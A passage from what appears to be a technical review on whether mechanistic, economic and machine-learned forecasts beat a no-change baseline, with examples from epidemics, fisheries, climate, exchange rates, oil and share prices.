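| SEIR with drifting transmission | 42 | 65 | 93 |
| No change | 47 | 61 | 71 |
| Autoregressive | 43 | 60 | 73 |
| SEIR with fixed transmission | 130 | 160 | 210 |

The semi-mechanistic model's skill relative to no change was about 0.11 at one week, −0.07 at two and −0.31 at three. These averages come from only 24, 23 and 22 forecasts, all from the same epidemic, so the small advantage at one week could easily be due to chance.

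Estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, help explain why the model did worse the further ahead it forecast. They fell almost continuously, from 2.9 in August 2014 to 1.3 in early November, 0.9 in early December and 0.3 in early February. A forecast that holds transmission constant is therefore nearly always too high. If there are 100 new cases and the reproduction number is 1.3, the model predicts 130 cases in the next round of infection. If the number has dropped to 0.9 by then, there will be 90, and the no-change forecast of 100 is much closer. The error also compounds, because the model multiplies by 1.3 again in the following round.

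So the semi-mechanistic model also assumes no change, but in transmission instead of cases. That assumption would have worked better in an epidemic spreading steadily. The SEIR model with fixed transmission did far worse because it could not reproduce the downturn. Most of the improvement over that model came from letting transmission drift, which is the part of the semi-mechanistic model that has no mechanism.

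Funk and colleagues nevertheless preferred the semi-mechanistic model because its probabilities were more reliable. They tested whether the outcomes looked like draws from the forecast distributions, and took a *p*-value of at least 0.1 to mean that the test had found no evidence of a problem. The model passed at one and two weeks, with *p*-values of 0.26 and 0.14, while the no-change forecast had *p*-values below 0.01. Reliable probabilities matter to someone who needs to know the chance that cases will exceed the number of beds.

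But the way they built the no-change ranges put that forecast at a disadvantage. They assumed that the underlying number of cases would not change at all, so the spread barely grew, from 41 cases at one week to 44 at three. For a random walk, the spread should grow by a factor of about 1.7 over that time. A no-change forecast with ranges based on past weekly changes would have been harder to beat, and forecast hubs now build theirs that way.

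The semi-mechanistic model also benefited from hindsight. Funk and colleagues tried 16 ways of turning the fitted model into a forecast and compared only the best-calibrated one with the simpler models. That version had been better calibrated than the others from early in the epidemic, so a careful forecaster could have found it at the time. But the version they published during the epidemic was poorly calibrated at every horizon.

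### Influenza and COVID-19 hubs

FluSight, the influenza forecast hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a much larger sample. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts of weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Teams submitted the forecasts in real time, over 18 weeks of the first season and 30 of the second. The paper used the same kind of no-change baseline as the COVID-19 hub.

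They report that six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22. But the six include the hub's own ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, and the 23 include both the ensemble and the baseline itself. Of the 21 models that teams submitted, five beat the baseline. For 2022–23, the same exclusions change the reported 12 of 18 to 11 of 16.

Mathis and colleagues label three submitted models as mechanistic in each season, one of them partly statistical. The models' relative weighted interval scores follow. A score below one means the model beat the baseline.

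| Season | Mechanistic model | Score on admissions | Score on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 2021–22 | MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 2021–22 | LosAlamos_NAU-CModel_Flu (partly statistical) | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| 2022–23 | MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 2022–23 | PSI-DICE | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2022–23 | JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

One of the three models beat the baseline in the first season, and two did in the second. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had the best score of all the models in 2022–23, after narrowly losing to the baseline the season before. In that earlier season, its central forecasts had a slightly smaller average error than the baseline's (22.3 admissions against 24.1), but its ranges were too narrow, and those meant to contain 95% of the outcomes contained only 63%.

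JHU_IDD-CovidSP had a much larger average error than the baseline when scored on admissions (175 against 80), but it beat the baseline when scored on the logarithm of admissions. On the ordinary scale, forecasting 2,000 admissions when 1,000 occur is an error a hundred times as large as forecasting 20 when 10 occur, while on a logarithmic scale the two errors are almost the same. The model therefore probably made some very large errors in populous states or near the peak and forecast reasonably well elsewhere.

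The difference between the seasons fits the earlier calculations about when no change is hard to beat. In 2022–23, national admissions rose to 26,600 a week in early December and fell to 3,000 by the end of January, so a no-change forecast was bound to do badly during both the rise and the fall. The first evaluation covered a smaller, late wave. Ten submitted models appear under the same name in both seasons, and all ten scored better relative to the baseline in the second. Some may have improved, since the teams were forecasting a new kind of data in the first season, but a weaker baseline would have improved the relative scores of all ten.

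The models had their biggest advantage over no change in a fast-moving season, but their forecasts that season were very unreliable for some weeks. For one week in November 2022, the ensemble's 95% ranges for the week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of the states and territories. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest figure was 15%.

More models have beaten the baseline since then. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline did better than only nine of 28 submitted models. CDC scored that season's forecasts on the logarithm of admissions, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier counts, which were based on admissions themselves. Stapper and Funk's comparison of ten baselines showed that such counts also depend heavily on which baseline is used.

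Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, cover the three seasons from 2022 to 2025, with forecasts for the current week and the next three. The ensemble that CDC uses beat the no-change baseline in every season:

| Season | Ensemble's score relative to no change, national | The same, states and territories |
|---|---|---|
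| 2022–23 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2024–25 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Its largest lead came in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly.

Ensembles can still do worse than the no-change forecast, however. Frutos and colleagues also tried ensembles that gave more weight to models with good recent scores. In 2022–23, three national ensembles that used a weighted mean had scores 1.6 to 2.5 times as bad as the no-change forecast's. Their central forecasts were only about 15% to 22% less accurate than the baseline's, so their poor scores came mostly from their forecast ranges. A single model with an extreme upper limit can raise a mean sharply but has much less effect on a median, which may be why the median ensembles didn't have this problem.

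The ensembles mix mechanistic and statistical models, so their success is little evidence for the value of the mechanisms. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of model over ten seasons. Up to 2019–20, when the teams forecast doctor visits for influenza-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones. In the four later seasons of hospital forecasts, there was no consistent difference. Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of years a team had taken part, so some of the differences between models may be due to the people running them.

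The labels "mechanistic" and "statistical" are uncertain. A renewal-equation model calculates new infections from earlier infections and an estimated reproduction number. CDC's 2023–24 evaluation counts any model with "renewal" in its description as mechanistic. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists a renewal-equation model, CEPH-Rtrend_covid, among the best individual models at the US COVID-19 hub, alongside time-series and machine-learning models. Mathis and colleagues labelled an influenza model from the same series, CEPH-Rtrend_fluH, as statistical. If it also used a renewal equation, CDC's later rule would have raised the number of mechanistic models in 2022–23 from three to four, and the number of those that beat the baseline on admissions from two to three.

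CDC warned again for the 2025–26 season that its ensemble may miss rapid changes. *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (CDC, 2026) reports that accuracy had declined during rapid changes that season too. That week, 32 groups contributed 41 forecasts.

COVID-19 was a harder test for mechanistic models because governments kept changing restrictions and testing rules. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* collected forecasts for ten weeks during the second wave in late 2020. In Poland, MOCOS-agent1, which simulates individual people, had an average error of 13,273 cases one week ahead, against 28,164 for no change. At two weeks, its error was 31,610 against 52,890. It also beat a simple extrapolation of recent growth at both horizons. For deaths, its errors were 194 against 437 for no change at one week and 420 against 834 at two.

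In Germany, a compartment model called UCLA-SuEIR missed weekly cases by an average of 25,012 one week ahead and 47,747 two weeks ahead, while the no-change forecast missed by 18,475 and 32,690. For deaths, the model was slightly more accurate than no change, with average errors of 456 against 479 one week ahead and 827 against 835 two weeks ahead.

Across the whole study, several models beat the no-change baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only at shorter horizons for cases. People who will die within the next few weeks have often already been infected, so recent case numbers help predict future deaths. New cases depend on infections that have not happened yet and on how many people get tested. In November 2020, Germany's public health institute said that a change in testing had made the latest case numbers hard to compare with earlier ones.

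Simulated outbreaks avoid such disruptions. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025), 14 models forecast hospital admissions in 324 simulated outbreaks. Mechanistic models improved relative to statistical ones as the horizon lengthened from 7 to 14 days, whereas in Sierra Leone the semi-mechanistic model fell behind. A correct mechanism should help more at longer horizons because it can predict a peak that recent values don't show. The simulations may have favoured the mechanistic models if the two used similar equations, although the study also checked its results on Swedish COVID-19 data.

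### Forecasting disease over a decade

*Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (Vollset and colleagues, 2024) presents the Global Burden of Disease study's forecasts of deaths and illness. The forecasts come mainly from statistical models that link disease to causes such as smoking and poverty, and do not simulate transmission from person to person. To measure skill, the researchers forecast 2010–19 from earlier data and compared the errors with those of a baseline that held the 2009 values constant.

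Over ten years, that baseline is easy to beat for any disease with a steady trend. If a death rate falls by 3% a year, it is 26% lower after a decade, so the 2009 value is about 36% too high. A forecaster who expected a fall of 2% a year would underestimate the speed of the decline by a third, but would still be only about 11% too high in the final year, which gives a skill of about 0.7 for that year. Extrapolating the trend before 2009 would be a harder baseline to beat.

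The test period also ended just before death rates jumped across much of the world in the COVID-19 pandemic, so the skill scores cover only a decade of mostly gradual change.

### Yellowfin tuna

Fisheries scientists can't count all the fish in an ocean, so they estimate a stock's size from catches and from abundance indices, such as the number of fish caught for a given amount of fishing. *Validation of stock assessment methods: is it me or my model talking?* (Kell et al., 2021) uses yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean to show how to test these estimates with hindcasts.

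They were dissatisfied with two common checks. One looks for patterns in the residuals, the differences between the fitted model and the data. If the model is too low for ten years in a row, for example, it is probably missing something. But a modeller can remove the pattern by adding parameters until the curve follows the data, whether or not the data justify the additions.

The other check is retrospective analysis. The modeller removes the most recent years of data one at a time, refits the model, and sees whether its estimates of past stock size change. Large changes suggest that next year's data will overturn this year's advice. However, a useless model can pass this check if its estimates don't depend on the data, for example if it always estimates the stock at one million tonnes.

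A hindcast is harder to pass by either route, because the model has to predict observations that were not used to fit it. Kell and colleagues removed the latest abundance indices but kept the catches, refitted the model, and predicted the missing indices up to three years ahead. They scored the predictions with MASE, which compares the model's error with that of a no-change forecast.

A simple biomass model shows why they kept the catches:

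$$B_{t+1}=B_t+r\,B_t\left(1-\frac{B_t}{K}\right)-C_t$$

Here *B* is the total weight of the stock, *C* is the catch, and *r* and *K* are the growth rate and carrying capacity from the logistic equation. A stock of 800,000 tonnes with a growth rate of 0.4 and a carrying capacity of two million tonnes produces 192,000 tonnes of new fish a year. If boats catch 250,000 tonnes a year, the stock shrinks by about 7% in the first year and by 24% over three years. The model should therefore predict a falling index, while the no-change forecast predicts the same index as before. If the index has an error of 15%, the first year's fall is hard to detect, but the fall over three years should usually be clear.

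This task is easier than a real forecast because the model is given the future catches, which a forecaster would not know. It still suits the model's purpose, because managers want to know what will happen to the stock if they allow a particular catch. If the model can't predict the index better than assuming no change from last year, even with the catches known, managers have little reason to trust its predictions.

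Kell and colleagues compared detailed models that combine several kinds of data with a much simpler model of total biomass. They treat validation as a matter of degree instead of pass or fail, and suggest using prediction skill to weight the models. A follow-up, *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* (2024), develops this into a way of accepting, rejecting and weighting models.

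Such weights need care when there are few held-out years, because a difference in MASE between two models may come from a single unusual year. A model can also predict an index well and still estimate the stock wrongly. The index is proportional to abundance, but scientists have to estimate the ratio between them. A model with twice as many fish, each half as likely to be caught, can predict a similar index but lead to different advice about the safe catch.

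### Global temperature over decades

Climate projections cover much longer periods than epidemic forecasts, so scientists have to wait decades to test them. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published one of the first projections that is now old enough to test. They used a climate model to project global temperature under three scenarios for greenhouse gases and other influences. Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, found the projection more accurate than a no-change forecast.

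Hansen's middle scenario beat no change even though it projected too much warming. Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, found that it had overestimated the warming since publication by roughly half. They attribute much of the excess to greenhouse gases, especially methane and halocarbons, rising less than the scenario assumed. For example, if the actual warming is 0.6 °C and the projection is 0.9 °C, the projection misses by 0.3 °C and no change misses by 0.6 °C, which gives a skill of 0.5. Any projection of warming beats no change if it is less than twice the actual warming.

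Hausfather and colleagues scored the warming rates in projections published between 1970 and 2007, giving zero to a forecast of no warming and one to a perfect forecast. The average score was 0.69. Most projections were consistent with the observed warming, particularly after allowing for errors in the assumed greenhouse gas levels and other influences on climate.

The advantage over no change depends strongly on the forecast horizon. Suppose the world warms by 0.02 °C a year, and each year's temperature departs from that trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. A forecaster adds a trend to the last observed temperature. The table gives the forecast's skill relative to no change, measured by squared error, for the correct trend and for one that is 50% too fast, at 0.03 °C a year.

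| Years ahead | Mean squared error of no change (°C²) | Skill with the correct trend | Skill with a trend 50% too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0204 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 67% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 89% | 67% |

One year ahead, even the correct trend hardly helps, because the warming is only a fifth of the usual departure from the trend. Twenty years ahead, a badly exaggerated trend wins easily. (Real departures are not independent from year to year, since El Niño and large volcanic eruptions can affect several years, but the pattern would be similar.)

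Beating a no-change forecast after 20 years is therefore weak evidence that a climate model predicts the right amount of warming. It is stronger evidence against the idea that the climate would not warm at all, which was a serious alternative in 1988.

### The argument over a no-change climate

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) argued that no change was the right benchmark for climate policy. In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, they described global temperature as varying irregularly on all relevant time scales and saw nothing unusual in the late twentieth century. They applied the no-change forecast to annual temperatures from 1850 to 2007. Its mean absolute error was 0.18 °C for forecasts 20 years ahead and 0.24 °C for forecasts 50 years ahead. They concluded that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers.

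They then tested a warming rate of 0.03 °C a year, which they took from a 1992 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). From 1992 to 2008, forecasts using this rate had practically the same errors as the no-change forecast. They acknowledged that this sample was small and that a proper test needed a longer horizon, so they applied the same rate to the years from 1851 to 1975. Its errors over that period were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

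That longer test does not evaluate the IPCC's projection, because it applies the 0.03 °C a year projected for a future with rapidly rising greenhouse gases to a period when they rose slowly. Carbon dioxide rose by only about 45 parts per million in the 124 years from 1851 to 1975, but by about 70 in little more than three decades after 1992. A climate model given the actual greenhouse gas levels of the nineteenth century would have projected much less warming.

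The small historical errors have the same weakness. Much of the record comes from a time when the forces acting on the climate changed slowly, so it shows how well a no-change forecast works under those conditions. If the world warms by 0.02 °C a year, a no-change forecast misses by about 0.4 °C after 20 years, more than double the historical average error of 0.18 °C. So the baseline can't be chosen from past temperatures alone. Green and colleagues chose theirs because they saw no reason to expect a trend, but the physics of greenhouse gases is a reason to expect one.

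Their demand for a comparison with simple forecasts was reasonable, though, and other forecasters took it up. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, Fildes and Kourentzes (2011) compared statistical time-series models with forecasts from a climate model of the UK's Hadley Centre. The statistical models performed strongly and, according to the tests, contained information missing from the climate model's forecasts. Fildes and Kourentzes recommended combining the two approaches instead of abandoning climate models.

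### Forecasts for the next ten years

A decadal forecast starts a climate model from the present state of the ocean and atmosphere and runs it ten years ahead. At this range, the warming trend and natural fluctuations are similar in size. *An evaluation of decadal probability forecasts from state-of-the-art climate models* (Suckling and Smith, 2013) tested hindcasts from the European ENSEMBLES project.

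Their main benchmark was an empirical forecast they call dynamic climatology. To forecast five years ahead, for example, it adds each five-year change observed elsewhere in the record to the latest observed temperature, which gives a range of possible outcomes. This is a no-change forecast with the usual drift and a realistic spread added, and it uses no physics.

For global temperature, both the climate models and dynamic climatology beat a fixed distribution of past temperatures, the probabilistic version of the long-run mean forecast, but dynamic climatology often did better than the climate models. The fixed distribution was fairly easy to beat because the average of past temperatures is usually too low in a warming world. Dynamic climatology removes most of that error by starting from the latest temperature, and the climate models did not clearly improve on that.

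The short record limits how firmly anyone can rank physical and empirical models. The hindcasts started at five-year intervals from 1960, so neighbouring ten-year forecasts overlap, and half a century contains only five separate decades. Suckling and Smith expect physical models to overtake empirical ones eventually, because a changing climate makes past changes a poorer guide to future ones. They recommend including empirical forecasts in every large evaluation, since comparing climate models only with one another can't show when they start to outperform empirical ones.

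## Economic and machine-learned models against no change

Exchange rates and share prices are hard to forecast because traders who foresee a rise buy at once, which raises the price today and leaves less of the rise for later. This doesn't happen with epidemics or the climate. Both economists' equations and machine-learning models have struggled to beat the no-change forecast on exchange rates and share prices. Machine-learning models beat it easily on simulated physical systems, where fixed rules determine what comes next.

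### Exchange rates in the 1970s

Major currencies began to float in March 1973, and economists soon had models that fitted the new exchange rates reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen, the pound and a weighted average of currencies. All three are versions of one equation:

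$$s=a_0+a_1(m-m^*)+a_2(y-y^*)+a_3(r-r^*)+a_4(\pi-\pi^*)+a_5B+a_6B^*+u$$

Here *s* is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, *m* and *y* are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, *r* is the short-term interest rate, *π* is expected inflation and *B* is the accumulated trade balance. Asterisks mark the foreign country's variables, and *u* is the part of *s* that the equation leaves unexplained. The simplest model uses only money, income and interest rates, the second adds expected inflation, and the third adds the trade balances.

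The equation links the exchange rate to other quantities at the same date, so a forecast for next March needs next March's money supplies and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual values of these inputs, so errors in predicting the inputs could not explain the models' forecast errors.

They used a rolling origin, refitting each model every month from November 1976 and forecasting up to twelve months ahead. The data ran to June 1981. In their main comparison, no model had a smaller root mean square error than the no-change forecast at any horizon.

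The demand for money in the United States had shifted unexpectedly in those years, so Meese and Rogoff also tried replacing the money supplies with price levels. The table gives that version's root mean square errors, which are roughly percentages.

| Exchange rate | Months ahead | No change | The three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 to 3.78 |
| Dollar/mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 to 17.52 |
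| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 to 4.42 |
| Dollar/yen | 12 | 18.31 | 20.55 to 21.80 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 to 2.94 |
| Dollar/pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.28 to 14.77 |
| Weighted average | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 to 2.48 |
| Weighted average | 12 | 8.65 | 9.45 to 10.48 |

The models' best result here was a tie with the no-change forecast, for the yen at one month. That forecast was also inaccurate, typically missing the yen by 18% over a year.

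A few other versions beat no change. With a different measure of expected inflation, the largest model was about 2% better for the weighted average at twelve months. But Meese and Rogoff tried so many versions that a few small improvements could easily be luck, and versions that beat no change for one currency or horizon usually did worse than no change for others. They did not run a formal significance test. The twelve-month forecasts also overlap heavily, because all of them come from less than five years of data. The study is therefore strong evidence that the models did not beat no change, but weaker evidence that they were truly worse.

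The starting state mattered here too. The equation's errors tend to last for months, so if it has recently put the mark 10% too low, it will probably do so next month. Meese and Rogoff corrected for this by carrying part of the latest error into the forecast, much as a modeller restarts a population model near the last count. Without the correction, the models did much worse, especially when forecasting one month ahead.

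Meese and Rogoff concluded that poorly estimated coefficients were not the main cause of the losses. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they took most of the coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. They tried a grid of plausible values, and none of the resulting models beat the no-change forecast at horizons under twelve months. The equations may instead have omitted something important, such as traders' expectations, or the relationships themselves may have shifted during the decade's oil shocks.

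### When a correct model predicts almost no change

Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, offer another explanation, which is that a correct model of exchange rates may have almost nothing to forecast. In a simple version of their argument, today's exchange rate depends on today's economic conditions and on the rate that traders expect next period:

$$s_t=(1-b)\,f_t+b\,E_t[s_{t+1}]$$

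Here *f* stands for the fundamentals, such as money supplies and incomes, and *E<sub>t</sub>* for what traders expect at time *t*. The discount factor *b*, between zero and one, is the weight on the expected future rate. Next period's rate depends on the rate expected after that, so when *b* is close to one, today's rate mostly reflects expectations about the distant future.

Suppose that a fraction *φ* of each change in the fundamentals carries over into the next change, and that the rest of the next change is unpredictable news, *ε*. Solving the model gives

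$$s_t-s_{t-1}=\frac{\varphi(1-b)}{1-b\varphi}\,(f_{t-1}-f_{t-2})+\frac{1}{1-b\varphi}\,\varepsilon_t$$

A forecaster can predict only the first term. As *b* approaches one, that term shrinks to zero while the effect of the news grows. The table shows how far a forecaster who knew the model exactly could cut squared error below that of the no-change forecast when *φ* is one half.

| Discount factor *b* | Effect of the last change in fundamentals | Best possible skill over no change |
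|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003% |

Engel and West calculate how much data a researcher would need to detect that such an exchange rate is not quite a random walk. With a discount factor of 0.5, about 55 observations would probably be enough. With 0.9, it would take more than 1,600, or over four centuries of quarterly data.

This explains why past data are of little use for forecasting, but Meese and Rogoff's models also used the later values of their inputs. In the simple model above, anyone who knew the next value of *f* could work out the news and calculate the exchange rate exactly. Explaining why their models failed therefore requires a further assumption, that traders react to news that does not yet show up in money supplies or incomes. If a central bank announces that it will expand the money supply next year, the exchange rate can move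 today while this month's money supply stays the same.

Exchange rates should then help to predict the fundamentals. Engel and West tested this with quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 for the dollar against the currencies of the six other G7 countries. They found some evidence of a modest link, mainly for nominal variables. They acknowledge that unobserved shocks that follow a random walk may instead dominate exchange rates, which would also fit their results.

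The size of the discount factor is also in dispute. In the standard monetary model, *b* equals *α*/(1 + *α*), where *α* measures how strongly the demand for money responds to interest rates. A *b* of 0.9 requires an *α* of 9, and a *b* of exactly one requires an infinite response. In a later paper also called *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, Kano notes that several studies have estimated a discount factor close to one. But in the version published in 2021, he objects that in a full two-country model, a discount factor of one would mean that the countries' residents insure each other perfectly against falls in consumption, which does not happen.

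Forecasters have reported some successes since 1983, often over longer horizons or by pooling data from many countries. Engel and West judged in 2004 that these had not proved robust, citing a large 2002 comparison by Cheung, Chinn and Pascual, which found that a model might do well for one exchange rate but not another. Some reported successes also depend on tests such as Clark and West's, which a model can pass even when its errors are larger than those of a no-change forecast. The original result concerns major floating currencies and may not hold for countries with much higher inflation. Chen and Rogoff (2003) describe another exception in the currencies of Australia, New Zealand and Canada, which move with the world prices of the commodities those countries export. This helps explain the currencies' movements, but a forecaster would still have to predict the commodity prices.

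### Oil prices and the newest information

For the three single currencies, Meese and Rogoff used the exchange rate on one day of each month. This avoided monthly averages, whose changes are partly predictable even when the underlying rate follows a random walk. Researchers who forecast the real (inflation-adjusted) price of oil usually worked with monthly averages, and they used the last monthly average as their no-change forecast.

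Suppose the price of oil rises steadily from 70 to 80 dollars during a month, for an average of 75. If the daily price follows a random walk, the best forecast of next month's average is 80. The usual no-change forecast is 75, which leaves out part of the rise that has already happened.

The cost of this is easy to calculate. Let the daily steps have variance *s*² and let each month have *n* trading days. The expected squared errors for next month's average are

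$$\frac{2n^2+1}{3n}\,s^2 \;\text{ from the last average,}\qquad \frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}\,s^2 \;\text{ from the last daily price.}$$

Suppose the daily price follows a random walk whose daily changes have variance *s*², and each month has 21 trading days. A no-change forecast of next month's average price then has an expected squared error of about 14.0*s*² if it uses this month's average and 7.5*s*² if it uses the last daily price, so using the last daily price removes a little under half of the squared error. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, put the gain for averaged monthly or quarterly series at up to 45%.

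That is larger than the gains that models had achieved over the old baseline. *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2011) reported reductions in squared error of up to 25% one month ahead and 24% three months ahead, using only data available at the time, including figures that agencies later revised. But if the price of oil followed an exact random walk, a model with a squared error 25% lower than that of the last average would have a squared error of 10.5*s*², about 40% larger than that of the last daily price.

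Studies of real oil prices found a similar result. *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited* (Ellwanger and Snudden, 2023) compared existing forecasts with a no-change baseline set at the end-of-month price. One month ahead, every forecast that had beaten the old baseline did worse than the new one. *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2025) repeated Baumeister and Kilian's work with the end-of-month baseline and found no consistently significant improvement from the models at short horizons. Forecasts based on futures prices, which traders agree today for later delivery, consistently beat no change only at longer horizons, which in the 2020 study meant more than six months.

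The comparison slightly favors the new baseline, which uses a price missing from the older models' data. Benmoussa and colleagues therefore also estimated the models with closing prices instead of averages. The forecasts improved considerably, so averaging had made the models less accurate as well as the baseline. Still, only the forecasts from futures prices significantly beat the end-of-month price.

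An ecologist who works with monthly averages of daily counts could have the same problem. The last daily count may be a better no-change forecast than the last monthly average, although if the counts are very noisy, it would be better to average over at least a few days.

### Neural networks on share prices

On series with low predictability, even the best forecast is only slightly better than no change. A study that compares several machine-learning models only with one another may therefore declare a winner that is worse than the last value. Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025) call for the naive comparison on such series in *Mind the Naive Forecast!*

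*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, from November 2026, shows how studies of share prices can miss this. It found no significant difference between neural networks and the no-change forecast in predicting the next day's S&P 500 index. The networks' inputs were the last five days of prices, economic indicators and trading signals. The benchmark tested five kinds of linear regression and 24 network designs, training each design 30 times from different random starting values. The no-change forecast had a root mean square error of 53.2 index points. The best design of each type of network averaged between 54.0 and 56.3, and the best regression had 54.6.

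This would not be visible on a chart. Every model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.997 with the actual index, as did the no-change forecast. When a series moves by less than 1% on a typical day, any forecast near yesterday's value looks very accurate plotted beside the actual values.

According to the benchmark, three common practices explain the much better results in some published studies. Two of these are leaving out the no-change forecast and training a network many times but reporting only the best run. Among 180 runs of the simplest networks, the best run, which nobody could have identified beforehand, had an error of 52.99, slightly below that of no change. The most stable design averaged 56.3.

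The third practice is to smooth the test data. Some researchers remove rapid fluctuations from the whole price series and then measure how well the network predicts the smoothed prices. This makes the task easier by removing much of the day-to-day movement, and it can also leak later prices into the forecast. Smoothing would help a no-change forecast too, so a fair comparison must score both forecasts on the same series. By the benchmark's estimate, the three practices together can make an error of about 55 points look like 34. Compared with the usual no-change error of 53, that would look like an improvement of more than a third.

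### The last value with an error range

*Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) extends the comparison to forecasts that give a range. Its simplest baseline takes the last value and adds and subtracts a margin based on past changes. To get a 95% range from 99 past changes, it sorts the changes by size and uses the 95th smallest as the margin. If that change is 12 and the last value is 200, the range runs from 188 to 212. The method has no parameters to fit.

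Manokhin compared it with 19 other methods on 2,217 series, including road traffic, electricity use and weather, always forecasting one step ahead. Some of the 19 were simple statistical rules and others used regression to learn their ranges from the data, but none was a neural network. He scored the ranges with the interval score.

The simple range scored better than six of the methods on most series and about as well as three others, but the remaining ten beat it on most series. The strongest, SPCI, beat it on 76% of series, and the simple range's score was typically 29% worse than SPCI's. Manokhin emphasises the simple range's wins and argues that researchers must always report this baseline. The results support reporting it, since several published methods failed to beat it, but they don't make it a good choice for someone who can run the better methods.

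The evidence is also weaker than the number of series suggests, because 862 of them came from a single collection of traffic data, and traffic on different roads tends to rise and fall together. SPCI won on 96% of the traffic series, but the simple range beat it on about 37% of the non-traffic series.

DeepNPTS, the only neural network in the paper, was tested separately on six data sets, with forecasts up to 24 hours or 30 days ahead. The last-value forecast had the worst average rank of the eight methods, while DeepNPTS ranked fourth. Most of these series have daily or weekly cycles, which make the last value a poor forecast for most of the period. The exchange-rate data were an exception, and there the last value ranked ahead of DeepNPTS, consistent with Meese and Rogoff's result four decades earlier.

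DeepNPTS's 95% ranges were far too narrow, containing only 66% of the outcomes, compared with 76% for the last-value forecast and 85% for a version that uses the value from one season earlier. Manokhin did not tune the network for this test, so another configuration might do better. The last-value forecast's ranges were too narrow because they do not widen with the horizon.

Manokhin also tested a rule that forecasts each horizon with either the last value or the seasonal value, whichever had smaller errors in the training data. On the four hourly data sets, the last value was better one step ahead, and the seasonal value was better after two or three steps. The rule followed the better of the two but still ranked slightly behind DeepNPTS on average across the six data sets.

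### Learned models of chaotic systems

Machine-learning models do much better on simulated chaotic systems. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 such systems in *Model Scale versus Domain Knowledge in Statistical Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*. Large general-purpose models forecast best, staying accurate for up to about two dozen Lyapunov times. Methods that built in some knowledge of physics kept an advantage when data were scarce.

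The no-change forecast is a very weak baseline on these systems. On a smooth cycle, its error typically reaches half a standard deviation after 8% of a cycle. The Lorenz-63 system circles roughly once every 0.75 time units and has a Lyapunov time of about 1.1 units, so a no-change forecast would reach that error after about a twentieth of a Lyapunov time. A model that stays below that error for one Lyapunov time lasts about twenty times as long, but it may still be a poor model of the system. A harder baseline would search the record for the most similar past state and repeat what followed.

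*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, a model trained in advance on simulated systems. Most learned models need training on each new system, but DynaMix can continue a series from an unfamiliar system without refitting. It reproduced the long-term behaviour of new systems better than general-purpose forecasting models such as Chronos, with about 0.1% as many parameters. Its short-term forecasts were often better too, even on some real series such as traffic and weather.

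"Long-term behaviour" here means how often the system visits each of its states and how strongly it oscillates, at horizons too long for any forecast to predict the exact path. Comparing a model's forecast errors with those of a no-change forecast can't measure this, because at long horizons a single realistic run has about the same error as the no-change forecast. A researcher who wants to know how often a system reaches an extreme state therefore needs a different test.

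Simulations give learned models clean data generated by fixed rules. Share prices are noisy, and the rules behind them can change, so a model's success on the Lorenz system is little reason to expect success on the S&P 500.

### Forecasting language models' test scores

The no-change forecast is also useful for predicting how well AI models will do on future tasks. Developers usually judge a language model by its average score on a fixed set of questions, whatever their age. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) instead groups the questions by date and tries to predict the same model's score on the next period's questions.

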